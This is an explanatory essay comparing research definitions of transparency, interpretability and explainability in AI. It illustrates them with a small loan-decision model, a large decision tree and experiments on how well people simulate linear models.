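# Transparency, Interpretability and Explainability of AI Models: Definitions and How They Relate

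## What the three words are about, with a small loan model as an example

Transparency, interpretability and explainability describe how far people can see into an AI model or understand what it does. The words appear in machine learning research, companies' ethical principles, technical standards and law. All three can cover different requests. A bank customer may want to know why a model turned down a loan application. A regulator may want the data the bank used to train that model, and a researcher may want to know what happens inside a chatbot between the question and the answer. Meeting one request does not automatically meet the others, and much of the argument over the three words is about when it does.

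Laws and courts use the words too, and researchers disagree about what they mean. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) uses "transparency" to mean access to a system's code and data. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) uses it to mean that a model is understandable on its own. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt uses it to mean information about how people design, test and govern a system.

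### A trained model

A model is a calculation that takes inputs (facts about a loan applicant, say, or the words of a question), combines them with stored numbers called parameters, and produces an output. In most modern AI, nobody chooses the parameters by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, sets them. Developers run large numbers of examples through a network of simple connected units called neurons. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce them. The finished model therefore follows a procedure that no programmer wrote.

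The running example is a much smaller model that a reader can check by hand. It decides on loan applications and has four yes/no inputs, or features: low income (L), previous default (P), high debt (D) and short employment (S). It refuses a loan if (L and P) or D, that is, if the applicant has both a low income and a previous default, or has high debt. Later sections will return to two applicants.

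| | Low income (L) | Previous default (P) | High debt (D) | Short employment (S) | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | yes | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| Applicant B | yes | yes | yes | no | refuse |

Four yes/no features allow 16 different applicants. The model refuses ten of them: the eight with high debt, and the two without high debt who have both a low income and a previous default. The other six get their loan.

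A lender could store the same decisions as a points score, which looks more like what training produces. Low income adds 2 points, a previous default 2, high debt 4 and short employment 1, and the lender refuses anyone with 4 points or more. The four point values and the threshold are the model's five parameters. Checking all 16 applicants confirms that the score and the rule always agree. Short employment never changes a decision, because the other three features always add up to an even number. Their highest total below 4 is therefore 2, and the extra point only raises it to 3. But someone who only read the numbers could easily conclude that short employment sometimes leads to a refusal. Even when all five parameters are visible, the reader has to work something out before understanding what the model does.

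### Access without understanding

Disclosure means making a model's code, weights, rules or training data available to someone, whether or not that person can understand them. Some developers now disclose almost everything. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes such a release by the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, with transparency as one of its stated aims. The release includes the final weights of six language models (models that produce text), 380 saved intermediate versions, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 repositories of code. The largest model has about 379 billion parameters.

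Other releases disclose less about the training but include even more numbers. Kimi, the AI service of the Chinese company Moonshot, announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, and according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) its weights became public on July 26. A person who read one parameter per second, without sleeping, would need about 89,000 years to read them all. As with the points score, the person could read every number and still not know what the numbers do.

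People often call a model they cannot see into a "black box." Mittelstadt explains that the term covers two situations: the model's workings may be unknown or inaccessible to the observer, or the observer may know them but find them too complex to make sense of. Disclosure alone solves only the problem of access. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, notes that people can follow a deep neural network's computations step by step while it remains unclear what those steps mean in human concepts.

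The inner workings of the largest models "remain poorly understood," according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic has the full weights of its own models, yet its research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, said of large language models in late 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally." Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to fully explain the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved substantially towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months.

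Researchers may understand the parts of a model better than the whole. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B: about 90% of the audited neuron units have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages shift with the threshold for what counts as one job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also argue that single neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Knowing what many individual neurons respond to is useful, but it is not enough to explain how they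 jointly produce an answer.

### Four things a definition has to settle

The question "Is this model understandable?" therefore can't be answered as it stands. A definition of transparency, interpretability or explainability has to specify what people are supposed to understand, who those people are, what form the information takes, and how faithful it must be to the model.

People may want to understand the whole model, one of its parts, a single decision, or the training that produced the model. A global account describes the model's behaviour on all inputs. "Short employment never changes the outcome" is a global statement about the loan model, and checking it requires looking at all 16 applicants. A local account explains one decision. If someone's only problem is high debt, "the model refused this person because of high debt" is a correct local explanation, even if it doesn't mention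 that income and past defaults can also matter. Mittelstadt notes that a local explanation need not retrace every step, and that naming one feature value with a critical influence on the output can be enough.

Questions about training are a separate matter. *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms* (2021) distinguishes insight into the model from insight into the whole process around it, such as where the data came from, how the developers split it for training and testing, and which team is responsible. Someone could know the loan rule without knowing whose repayment records it was based on, and a regulator with a complete file on the training data might not be able to say what the model will do with Applicant A.

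The audience is the person or group for whom a model is supposed to be understandable. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) starts from the idea that people should ask to whom a system is interpretable, rather than whether it is interpretable. For the loan model, the audience could be the applicant, the loan officer, the regulator or the data scientist who maintains it. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) warns against ranking audiences from novice to expert and giving the experts the detail, because a person's role and technical knowledge are separate things. An auditor may need detail about single features, just as a developer does, while knowing much less about machine learning.

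The form matters because it can make the same facts easy or hard to use. The loan model's decisions can be presented as a one-line rule, a table of 16 rows, a points score or a few sentences of English. With the rule, people read the model itself. This makes it an inherently interpretable model, which is one built in a form its users can read directly, such as a short list of rules. This limits the model's size because, according to Mittelstadt, a person can at present grasp a whole model at once only if it is fairly simple, with few features, interactions or rules.

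For larger models, researchers usually turn to post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure produces the explanation after training, instead of someone reading it directly off the model. One common procedure trains a second, simpler model to imitate the first. Suppose the lender keeps the loan model on a server and shows nobody the rule. An outsider submits all 16 possible applications, records the answers, and looks for the best imitation that uses only one feature. The outsider finds "refuse if high debt," which matches the loan model on 14 of the 16 applications. Researchers often call such an imitation an "explanation," which Mittelstadt finds confusing. The imitation is better thought of as a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original model, and those statements may be right or wrong.

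This explanation leads to some wrong predictions. It implies that people without high debt get their loans, but the loan model refuses two kinds of applicant without high debt, including Applicant A's kind. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model did to reach its output. This explanation matches the model's decisions for 14 of the 16 kinds of applicant, but it misinforms applicants of the other two kinds.

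Suppose the lender actually uses the points score. The rule "(L and P) or D" gives the right answer for every applicant, but the score never tests whether low income and a previous default occur together. It adds points and compares the total with 4. The rule is a faithful account of the score if an explanation only has to identify which combinations of features lead to refusal, but not if it has to give the steps of the calculation.

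Nobody can try every input to a large network, so people tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible, which is risky. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that the same kind of error occurs in AI research, where several widely used methods can produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random weights, which have not been trained and so have learned nothing. If a method's explanation of such a network is as convincing as its explanation of a trained one, then its convincingness is no evidence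 that the method has found something real in the trained network.

### What it takes for one property to imply another

One property implies another if anything that has the first must also have the second. The claim "if a lender discloses a model, the applicants can understand it" is an implication only if it holds for every model and every audience it covers. The loan model fits the claim, because a lender can print the rule on a leaflet and most applicants will be able to follow it. A hundred other short rules would also fit, but they would not prove the claim, since there are always more models to consider. A proof has to come from the definitions or, where there are few enough cases, from checking every one.

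By contrast, a single counterexample is enough to refute an implication. It needs only one model and one audience for which the first property is present and the second is missing. Kimi K3 would be one if a lender used it, because its weights are public but an ordinary loan applicant cannot understand the model from 2.8 trillion numbers. This refutation does not depend on how specialists resolve their dispute about neurons. That dispute would matter if the audience were interpretability researchers and the thing to understand were single neurons. Kimi K3 might then not be a counterexample, since Cammarata reports results for it similar to those for Qwen3-32B. Changing the answer to any of the four questions can turn a false implication into a true one, or the reverse.

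People can also rescue a refuted claim by narrowing it. For example, "Disclosing a rule with at most three conditions makes it understandable to adults who know how 'and' and 'or' work" is probably true, or close to it. Kimi K3 is no longer a counterexample because the narrower claim doesn't cover it, but for the same reason the claim doesn't help anyone who is worried about large models.

One of these words may imply another without the reverse being true, and publications sometimes make opposite claims about the same pair. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019) states, citing earlier work, that explainable models are "interpretable by default," but that interpretable models are not always explainable. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* treats many black box models as not interpretable but says that developers can still make them explainable, for instance by training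 a simpler model to imitate them. Each of those models would be a counterexample to the 2019 statement if both publications meant the same thing by "explainable," but they probably don't. If a model counts as explainable whenever a separate procedure can account for its outputs, it can be explainable without being interpretable. If "explainable" already requires that people can understand the model's own workings, explainable models are interpretable by definition.

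Many sensible claims about the three words describe tendencies rather than implications. One is that disclosure usually helps people understand a model. For example, the saved versions in the *K2-Horizon* release let researchers study how each ingredient of the training affects the result, which they could not do with the finished weights alone. An applicant who gets nothing out of Kimi K3's weights does not refute this claim. Testing it requires comparing many cases with and without disclosure, and the comparison may show that disclosure helps researchers a lot and customers very little.

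Mittelstadt writes that nobody can compute an explanation after a model has produced its output unless the right data were recorded. This is a strict implication from having the explanation to having the records, so one explanation produced without them would refute it. The loan model helps show why the claim is plausible. A bank that has kept its rule but lost an applicant's form knows that it refused the loan, but cannot tell whether the reason was high debt, low income together with a previous default, or both.

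## Lipton's 2016 definitions and the rival definitions in research

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) pointed out that many machine learning papers described their models as interpretable, but few said precisely what they meant. The literature suggested to Lipton that the word had no clear meaning, rather than an agreed definition that nobody had managed to write down. If so, claims about which models are interpretable only sounded scientific. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, and they looked for it in different features of their models.

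According to Lipton, people usually ask for an interpretation when a model's accuracy score leaves out something they care about. One model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care most urgently, it would have given these patients less care. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

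### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides interpretability into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A model is transparent if people can understand how it works. A post-hoc explanation gives people useful information about a trained model, often without showing how it works. Transparency can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or its training algorithm (algorithmic transparency).

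Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. The points score for loans easily meets this definition. Applicant A gets 2 points for low income, 2 for a previous default and 1 for short employment, which makes 5, and the lender refuses anyone with 4 or more. Lipton adds that a model's size can be judged by the whole model or by the number of steps needed for one output. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions, might have thousands of branches even though each applicant answers only a dozen questions. A person could then work out any single decision without being able to take in the whole tree.

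Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. Even a small model fails this test if its inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Lipton warns that an intuitive explanation of a parameter can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immune systems. The loan score's 1 point for short employment can mislead in a similar way, because it never changes a decision.

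Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, researchers can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning. Simulatability does not imply algorithmic transparency, because someone could memorize the loan rule without knowing anything about the procedure that produced it.

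Post-hoc explanations include written reasons, visualisations, and similar cases for comparison, such as other tumours that a diagnostic model treats like the current one. They also include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton warns that such explanations can be plausible but misleading, especially if developers optimise them to satisfy users. In one project, researchers trained one system to choose actions and used human players' explanations to train a second system to explain the first one's strategies. The second system learned to produce what a player would say, so its explanations may not describe why the first system acted as it did.

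### A large linear model and a human brain

Lipton uses these definitions to argue against the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. If a transparent model is one that a person can step through in reasonable time, then transparency depends on size, and any type of model can be too large. Suppose a lender uses a linear model with 10,000 features. Working out one decision by hand takes 10,000 multiplications and almost as many additions. At five seconds each, this takes about 28 hours.

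A neural network, by contrast, can be small enough for anyone to work through in a few seconds. The loan model can be written as a network with three neurons. One switches on if the applicant has both a low income and a previous default, and another switches on if the applicant has high debt. The third, the output neuron, signals a refusal if either of them is on. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable simply because of their type.

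"Reasonable time" is vague, but Lipton argues that the limits of human mental capacity keep the vagueness within a few orders of magnitude. Models vary far more in size, from five parameters in the loan score to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.

The argument depends on defining interpretability as simulatability. Under decomposability, the 10,000-feature model might still count as interpretable, because each feature contributes separately to the total. It fails only if people can't understand the features themselves. Lipton thinks this is common, because linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as neural networks. Under algorithmic transparency, linear models are clearly more interpretable. So Lipton has refuted the claim that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks, but not the weaker claim that they usually are, since the neural networks people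 worry about have many more than three neurons.

Lipton also argues from how we judge human decisions. A loan officer who refuses an application can say, "You already have too much debt," and most people would consider the decision interpretable. Yet nobody can follow the calculation in the officer's brain, and Lipton notes that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. The process that makes the decision may even differ from the one that produces the explanation. If the officer still counts as interpretable, then a black box can be interpretable, and interpretability does not require transparency. If interpretability does require transparency, then human decision-makers are not interpretable.

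This argument doesn't show that the officer's reasons are true. Lipton points out that people also give misleading explanations, such as when admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" disguise racial or gender discrimination. The comparison with humans shows that people often accept a low standard of interpretability, and a model that meets this standard may still give unfaithful explanations.

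### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Rudin thinks this standard is too low for important decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines an interpretable model as one whose designers have constrained its form to make it either useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. A lender could require, for example, that higher debt never improves an applicant's chances. "Explainable machine learning," by contrast, keeps the black box and adds a second model to explain it.

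Rudin argues that these explanations must be wrong. If an explanation were completely faithful to the black box, it would equal the black box, and people could use it instead. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell when. The one-feature imitation of the loan model, "refuse if high debt," agrees with the model 87.5% of the time.

The argument works against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but not against local ones, which can be entirely true without reproducing the rest of the model. A short explanation can also match a model on every input, as the rule "(L and P) or D" matches the points score. Rudin's practical advice still makes sense in that case, because the lender might as well replace the score with the rule.

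Rudin has a stronger objection, that an imitation may use different features from the original even when it gets every output right. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. The model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation could use race even if COMPAS does not. Like Mittelstadt, Rudin would rather not call such imitations explanations, and suggests "summaries of predictions" instead.

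Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. A three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. This evidence comes from data with a limited number of meaningful features, so it is much weaker support for replacing a model that works with images or text.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define the terms differently in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They describe interpretability, which they also call transparency, as a passive property, meaning how far a model makes sense to a human observer. Explainability is an active property that covers anything a model does to clarify how it works, and their final definition refers to the details or reasons that a model gives a particular audience. They call explainability the broader concept and include techniques that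 make a non-interpretable model explainable, so an explainable model need not be interpretable. It is less clear whether every interpretable model is explainable, because a rule printed on a leaflet is easy to understand but doesn't do anything. Their glossary blurs the distinction further by defining interpretability as an ability to explain.

*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) gives a stricter version. The paper surveys neural networks for data about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule. It calls a model "interpretable" if people can understand it directly, and "explainable" if it is still a black box but post-hoc techniques may help people understand its predictions. A model cannot be both, so the loan rule is interpretable but not explainable.

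Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, objects to treating the two as alternatives. Leblanc measures interpretability by how well a given person can understand a model just by looking at it, and regards transparency, meaning an understanding of each parameter and how they interact, as one aspect of this. But looking at a model doesn't reveal everything about it. For example, the four datasets in Anscombe's quartet look completely different on a graph but produce approximately the same straight-line model, so someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from. A model also doesn't directly show which training examples influenced it most. Leblanc concludes that people should use explanation techniques even on models they can already read.

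### When an explanation has to do more

In *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) treat explainability as more demanding than interpretability, whereas the definitions so far treat explaining as what people do when a model isn't interpretable. Gilpin and colleagues judge an explanation by its interpretability and completeness. An explanation is interpretable if it describes the inside of a system in terms simple and meaningful enough for the user, and it is more complete the more situations in which it lets people predict the system's behavior. An explainable system must offer both and be able to answer relevant questions and withstand an audit.

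A description of a model can easily be interpretable or complete without being both. "Refuse if high debt" is interpretable but incomplete, since it gives the wrong answer for two kinds of applicant. Gilpin and colleagues acknowledge that a list of all the parameters and operations in a neural network is perfectly complete, but few people could use it. They therefore write that explainable models are "interpretable by default" while the reverse is not always true. Explainable models are always interpretable because the definition requires it.

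Gilpin and colleagues do not always apply this standard. They also describe explainable models as ones that can summarise the reasons for a network's behaviour, gain users' trust "or" produce insights about causes. By this description, a model could count as explainable just by gaining trust with a simple and misleading story, which they consider unethical if users can't understand the story's limitations. The implication holds only if "explainable" keeps its stricter meaning.

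Physicists have a different reason to ask for more than interpretability. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use interpretability to refer to a model's structure, and explainability to refer to connecting that structure with existing scientific knowledge. If researchers can inspect what a layer of an image-processing network responds to but can't relate it to anything physically meaningful, the network is at least partly interpretable but not explainable. The loan rule would also be interpretable but not explainable if nobody knew why people with both a low income and a previous default tend not to repay.

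Gambhir and colleagues write that, in general, models that are explainable but not interpretable "do not exist," because researchers have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to physics. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't require researchers to understand a model's inner workings. One example is an opaque network that imitates a slower physics simulation. Researchers can test how it behaves in different conditions and compare the results with what physics predicts, and Gambhir and colleagues count this as enough interpretability to make the network explainable. Under Rudin's definition, the network would remain a black box.

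### Explaining as something people do

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, found 17 common terms in this field, which researchers often use interchangeably or define in circles. One circular definition is that something is explainable when we can interpret it. Sokol and Flach base their own definition on the purpose of an explanation, which is to produce understanding. They define explainability as a process in which someone uses background knowledge to reason about transparent information from a model in a particular context, and so comes to understand the model.

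If any ingredient is missing, the process fails. A small decision tree is explainable to people who know how to read one and what its features mean. In a very large tree, all the information is still visible, but many people can no longer reason about it. Sokol and Flach suggest having an algorithm do some of the reasoning, for instance by searching the tree for a similar case with a different outcome. This makes the tree explainable again without changing it. On this definition, transparent information is necessary for explainability but not sufficient.

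The same definition creates a problem for simulatability. Sokol and Flach argue that people can replicate a process without understanding it, and cite the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing the language. Similarly, a clerk could simulate the loan score for years by adding up the points correctly, yet never notice the basic fact that short employment makes no difference.

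Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue instead that something can be an explanation even if nobody understands it. They start from a classic account in the philosophy of science, in which people explain an event by deducing it from at least one law and the relevant facts. Their example is an 18-layer neural network that assesses breast tissue density in mammograms. To explain one of its classifications, someone could list the numbers that represent the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. The classification follows from these by deduction. Hardly anyone could understand this explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues maintain that it is still an explanation, because a deduction remains a deduction however long it gets. They apply the same reasoning to three other accounts of explanation,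 based on statistical laws, causal processes, and mechanisms made of interacting parts.

Complexity therefore makes a network harder to understand but never less explainable. For Erasmus and colleagues, the remedy is interpretation, which they define as something people do to an explanation to produce a more understandable one. Suppose a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. People can replace the full explanation with "the output equals the input," which is simpler and correct for every positive number but doesn't cover −3. They call this a local interpretation. Other interpretations approximate the original explanation or restate it in more familiar terms.

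Some philosophers object that an explanation must suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding something requires an explanation of it, but having an explanation doesn't guarantee understanding. They accept that their view allows many bad explanations. Gilpin and colleagues would agree that a full list of weights is complete, so the two groups agree on the facts but disagree about whether to call a network explainable when nobody can use the only explanation it comes with. The stricter use of the word is more helpful to a rejected applicant, because otherwise a printout of the weights would satisfy a right to an explanation.

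*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), short for General Framework for Generating Explanations, presents a method for recording where each claim in an explanation came from. Its definitions cover both the person who gives an explanation and the person who receives it. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive meaningful understanding from something, such as a model, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account intended to make an outcome understandable. In the loan example, an analyst interprets the model and writes a letter, which the applicant then has to interpret. The analyst may understand the model but write a confusing letter, so a model's interpretability to the analyst does not ensure that the applicant understands the result. Zhong says explicitly that tracing each claim to its source doesn't establish whether the explanation is correct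 or useful.

### Three kinds of transparency in a computer program

Transparency can be just as ambiguous. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) discusses systems that even skilled scientists struggle to understand, such as the software that selects which particle collisions to keep at the Large Hadron Collider. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and input data.

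All three kinds of transparency matter when a lender refuses a loan. An auditor might know that the lender's program refuses applicants if "(L and P) or D" without knowing how the code arrives at that result. Another auditor might have read the code without knowing that a clerk entered the wrong debt figure for one applicant. Creel argues that improving one kind sometimes improves another, but that the kinds are not necessarily connected.

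These categories don't match Lipton's exactly. Machine learning involves both a learning algorithm and the algorithm that the system learns. Lipton's algorithmic transparency is about the learning algorithm, whereas Creel's functional transparency covers both. A developer's claim that a model's "algorithm" is transparent could therefore refer to either one.

### The same sentence, true and false

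The table puts the definitions side by side. The last column gives the ordering that follows from each.

| Source | Transparency | Interpretability | Explainability | Implied ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | People can understand how the whole model, its parts or its training works | Covers both transparency and post-hoc explanation | No separate definition | Interpretable models need not be transparent |
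| Rudin | People understand how all the variables jointly relate | Designers constrain the model's form to make it useful or fit domain knowledge | A second model approximates a black box | Interpretable models supply their own explanations; explaining a black box does not make it interpretable |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | The model is understandable by itself | Passive property, also called transparency | The model gives an audience details or reasons that make it clear | Explainable models need not be interpretable |
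| *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* | No separate definition | The model itself provides understandable interpretations | Post-hoc techniques may make a black box's predictions understandable | Each excludes the other |
| Gilpin and colleagues | No separate definition | Users can understand a description of the system's internals | Interpretability plus completeness | Explainable implies interpretable, but not the reverse |
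| Gambhir and colleagues | Structural transparency is what interpretability means | People can understand or approximate the model's workings | People can connect the model with domain knowledge | Explainable implies at least partly interpretable, but not the reverse |
| Sokol and Flach | A property that lets a system convey information | A property of the same kind | Reasoning about transparent information leads to understanding | Explainable requires transparent information, but not the reverse |
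| Erasmus and colleagues | No separate definition | People can turn an explanation into a more understandable one | An explanation exists, whether or not anyone understands it | Interpretable implies explainable |
| Creel | Knowledge of the algorithm, of the code or of a particular run | No definition | No definition | No kind of transparency implies another |
| Zhong | No separate definition | An observer can derive meaningful understanding | Someone can construct and communicate an account | Neither guarantees the other |

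The claim that every interpretable model is explainable can be true or false depending on how the terms are defined, even when people agree on all the facts about the loan rule. It is true under Erasmus and colleagues' definitions, because interpretation always starts with an explanation. It is false in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, where the loan rule is a counterexample because people can read it directly. It is also false for Gambhir and colleagues, because people may understand a model's structure without being able to connect it with science.

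The reverse claim, "every explainable model is interpretable," is true under the definitions of Gilpin and colleagues and false under those of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Even careful authors can confuse the direction of the implication. Zhong describes one group of researchers as holding that interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability and that transparent models are explainable by default. The first claim implies that every explainable model is interpretable, while the second runs in the opposite direction and implies that every transparent model is explainable. Zhong then presents the view of Gilpin and colleagues as a reversal of this position, although they also treat interpretability as a prerequisite for explainability.

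### Whether the field needs a single definition

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey that shares its main title with the paper by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, acknowledges that there is no consensus on exact technical definitions but maintains that a "fuzzy notion" of the terms is not in dispute, and it uses interpretability and explainability interchangeably. That would be reasonable if the definitions differed only on borderline cases, but they conflict even on the loan rule, which is about as simple as a model can be.

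Rudin thinks interpretability can never have a single definition because it depends on the domain. Using only a few features makes a model easier to understand in some fields but not in others. *No silver bullet*, a paper that favours logically rigorous explanations, also considers a widely accepted definition unlikely, but treats this as a weakness in the case for interpretable models, because researchers recommend them for high-risk decisions without rigorously defining what they are recommending.

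Erasmus and colleagues report that the philosopher Krishnan goes further and argues that the search for definitions is misguided, because it encourages people to treat every problem with black boxes as a lack of transparency and to overlook other solutions. On fairness, for example, Leblanc notes that an interpretable model can discriminate through harmless-looking features that carry hidden information about race or sex, and that researchers mostly have to demonstrate fairness with statistics. A lender worried about discrimination might therefore learn more from comparing outcomes across groups than from reading the model. Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling, but they don't think it justifies giving up on defining interpretability while people still confuse it with explainability.

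Lipton asks anyone who claims that a model is interpretable to say which definition they are using, rather than asking everyone to adopt the same one. If they mean a form of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. If they mean post-hoc explanation, they should state what the explanation is for and provide evidence that it works. This is enough to test whether one property implies another, but results from studies that chose different definitions are harder to combine. It also won't satisfy courts and standards bodies, which need wording that applies to everyone. Some definitions also require further choices before researchers can apply them. To test whether a model is simulatable, for example, a researcher has to pick an audience and a time limit, then see whether those people can simulate the model within that time.

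## A decision tree too large for people to follow

Suppose a lender replaces the loan model with a decision tree of depth 20 and publishes every part of it. Each applicant starts at the first yes/no test, called the root, and follows a route of tests to a leaf, which holds the decision. The tree's depth is the number of tests on the longest route. Each test can split the applicants into two groups, so the tree can have 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves, although no single decision takes more than 20 tests.

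At five seconds per test, an applicant could check a decision in less than two minutes, but reading all 1,048,575 tests in the full tree at that speed would take about two months nonstop. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes the local complexity of a single decision from the global complexity of the whole tree. Depth limits local complexity, while global complexity grows with the number of leaves, because each leaf corresponds to one rule. A tree of depth 20 can still be small, with as few as 21 leaves, if every test sends some applicants straight to a decision.

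### The whole tree and one decision

The lender has disclosed everything, and each test makes sense on its own, which is roughly what Sokol and Vogt (2023) mean by a transparent model in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*. Nobody can keep a million rules in mind, so if interpretability requires people to grasp the whole model, the tree is a counterexample to "transparent implies interpretable". If people only have to reproduce one output, which is one way to read Lipton's simulatability, the tree easily meets that requirement.

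But a person can follow the path to a decision without understanding the decision. Written as a tree, the four-feature loan model could start by testing for low income. Applicants without a low income then face only the debt test. For applicants with a low income, the tree checks whether they have defaulted. It refuses those who have and applies the debt test to those who haven't.

Applicant B has a low income, a previous default and high debt. B's path has only two tests and ends in a refusal before the tree tests debt. Even with a clean repayment record, B would have been refused because of the debt, but B can only find this out by following a different path. From the original path alone, B might reasonably think that a clean record would have been enough to get the loan. In the lender's large tree, changing one answer near the root can lead to almost 20 tests that the applicant has never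 seen. Some tests on the original path may also have made no difference, and finding the shortest reason for a decision can be hard even for a computer.

### Why Sokol and Vogt think transparency is not enough

Building on Sokol and Flach's definition of explainability, Sokol and Vogt argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for comprehension, because a person or an algorithm still has to reason about what is visible. A large decision tree soon exceeds people's working memory. Sokol and Vogt cite the classic estimate that working memory holds about seven items, although with practice people can group several items into one.

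Sokol and Vogt's other example is a short linear formula whose inputs are embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model has computed to represent the data. People can read the formula, but reasoning about it doesn't help much because nobody knows what the inputs stand for. This example is weaker than the large tree, since Sokol and Vogt elsewhere require a transparent model to have understandable features, which this formula lacks.

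Sokol and Vogt also suggest making the large tree easier to follow by having an algorithm extract short rules from it. A separate procedure produces these rules after training, but Sokol and Vogt still regard them as truthful because they come from the tree itself, unlike an imitation model.

This works well for single decisions, but not always for the whole tree. Extracting every rule from a full tree of depth 20 gives 1,048,576 rules, which are no easier to understand than the tree. A shorter list has to leave something out or approximate, unless the tree is repetitive. If 16 of the 20 features were irrelevant and the other four followed the loan rule, "(L and P) or D" would describe every leaf exactly. But a large tree won't necessarily have such a simple description.

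### What people do with models they can see

In experiments, seeing how a model worked stopped helping people long before the model had a million parts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The first divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups used a linear model that predicted apartment prices in New York City. The model had either two or eight features, and its coefficients, such as the amount it added for each bathroom, were either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and on the typical ones the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same predictions after rounding.

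After practising on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. Their average errors on the typical apartments were as follows.

| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

Seeing the coefficients helped a lot with two features but not with eight. The group that saw all eight coefficients did worse than the other three groups. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same pattern among 750 new participants who saw lower prices. Anyone with a calculator and a few minutes could calculate an eight-feature linear model's prediction exactly, so the model should count as simulatable. The size of the errors suggests that many participants estimated instead, so people may not simulate a model even when they could do so in reasonable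 time.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people noticed when the model was badly wrong. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The difference essentially disappeared in the fourth experiment, when participants saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the extra detail had overloaded people.

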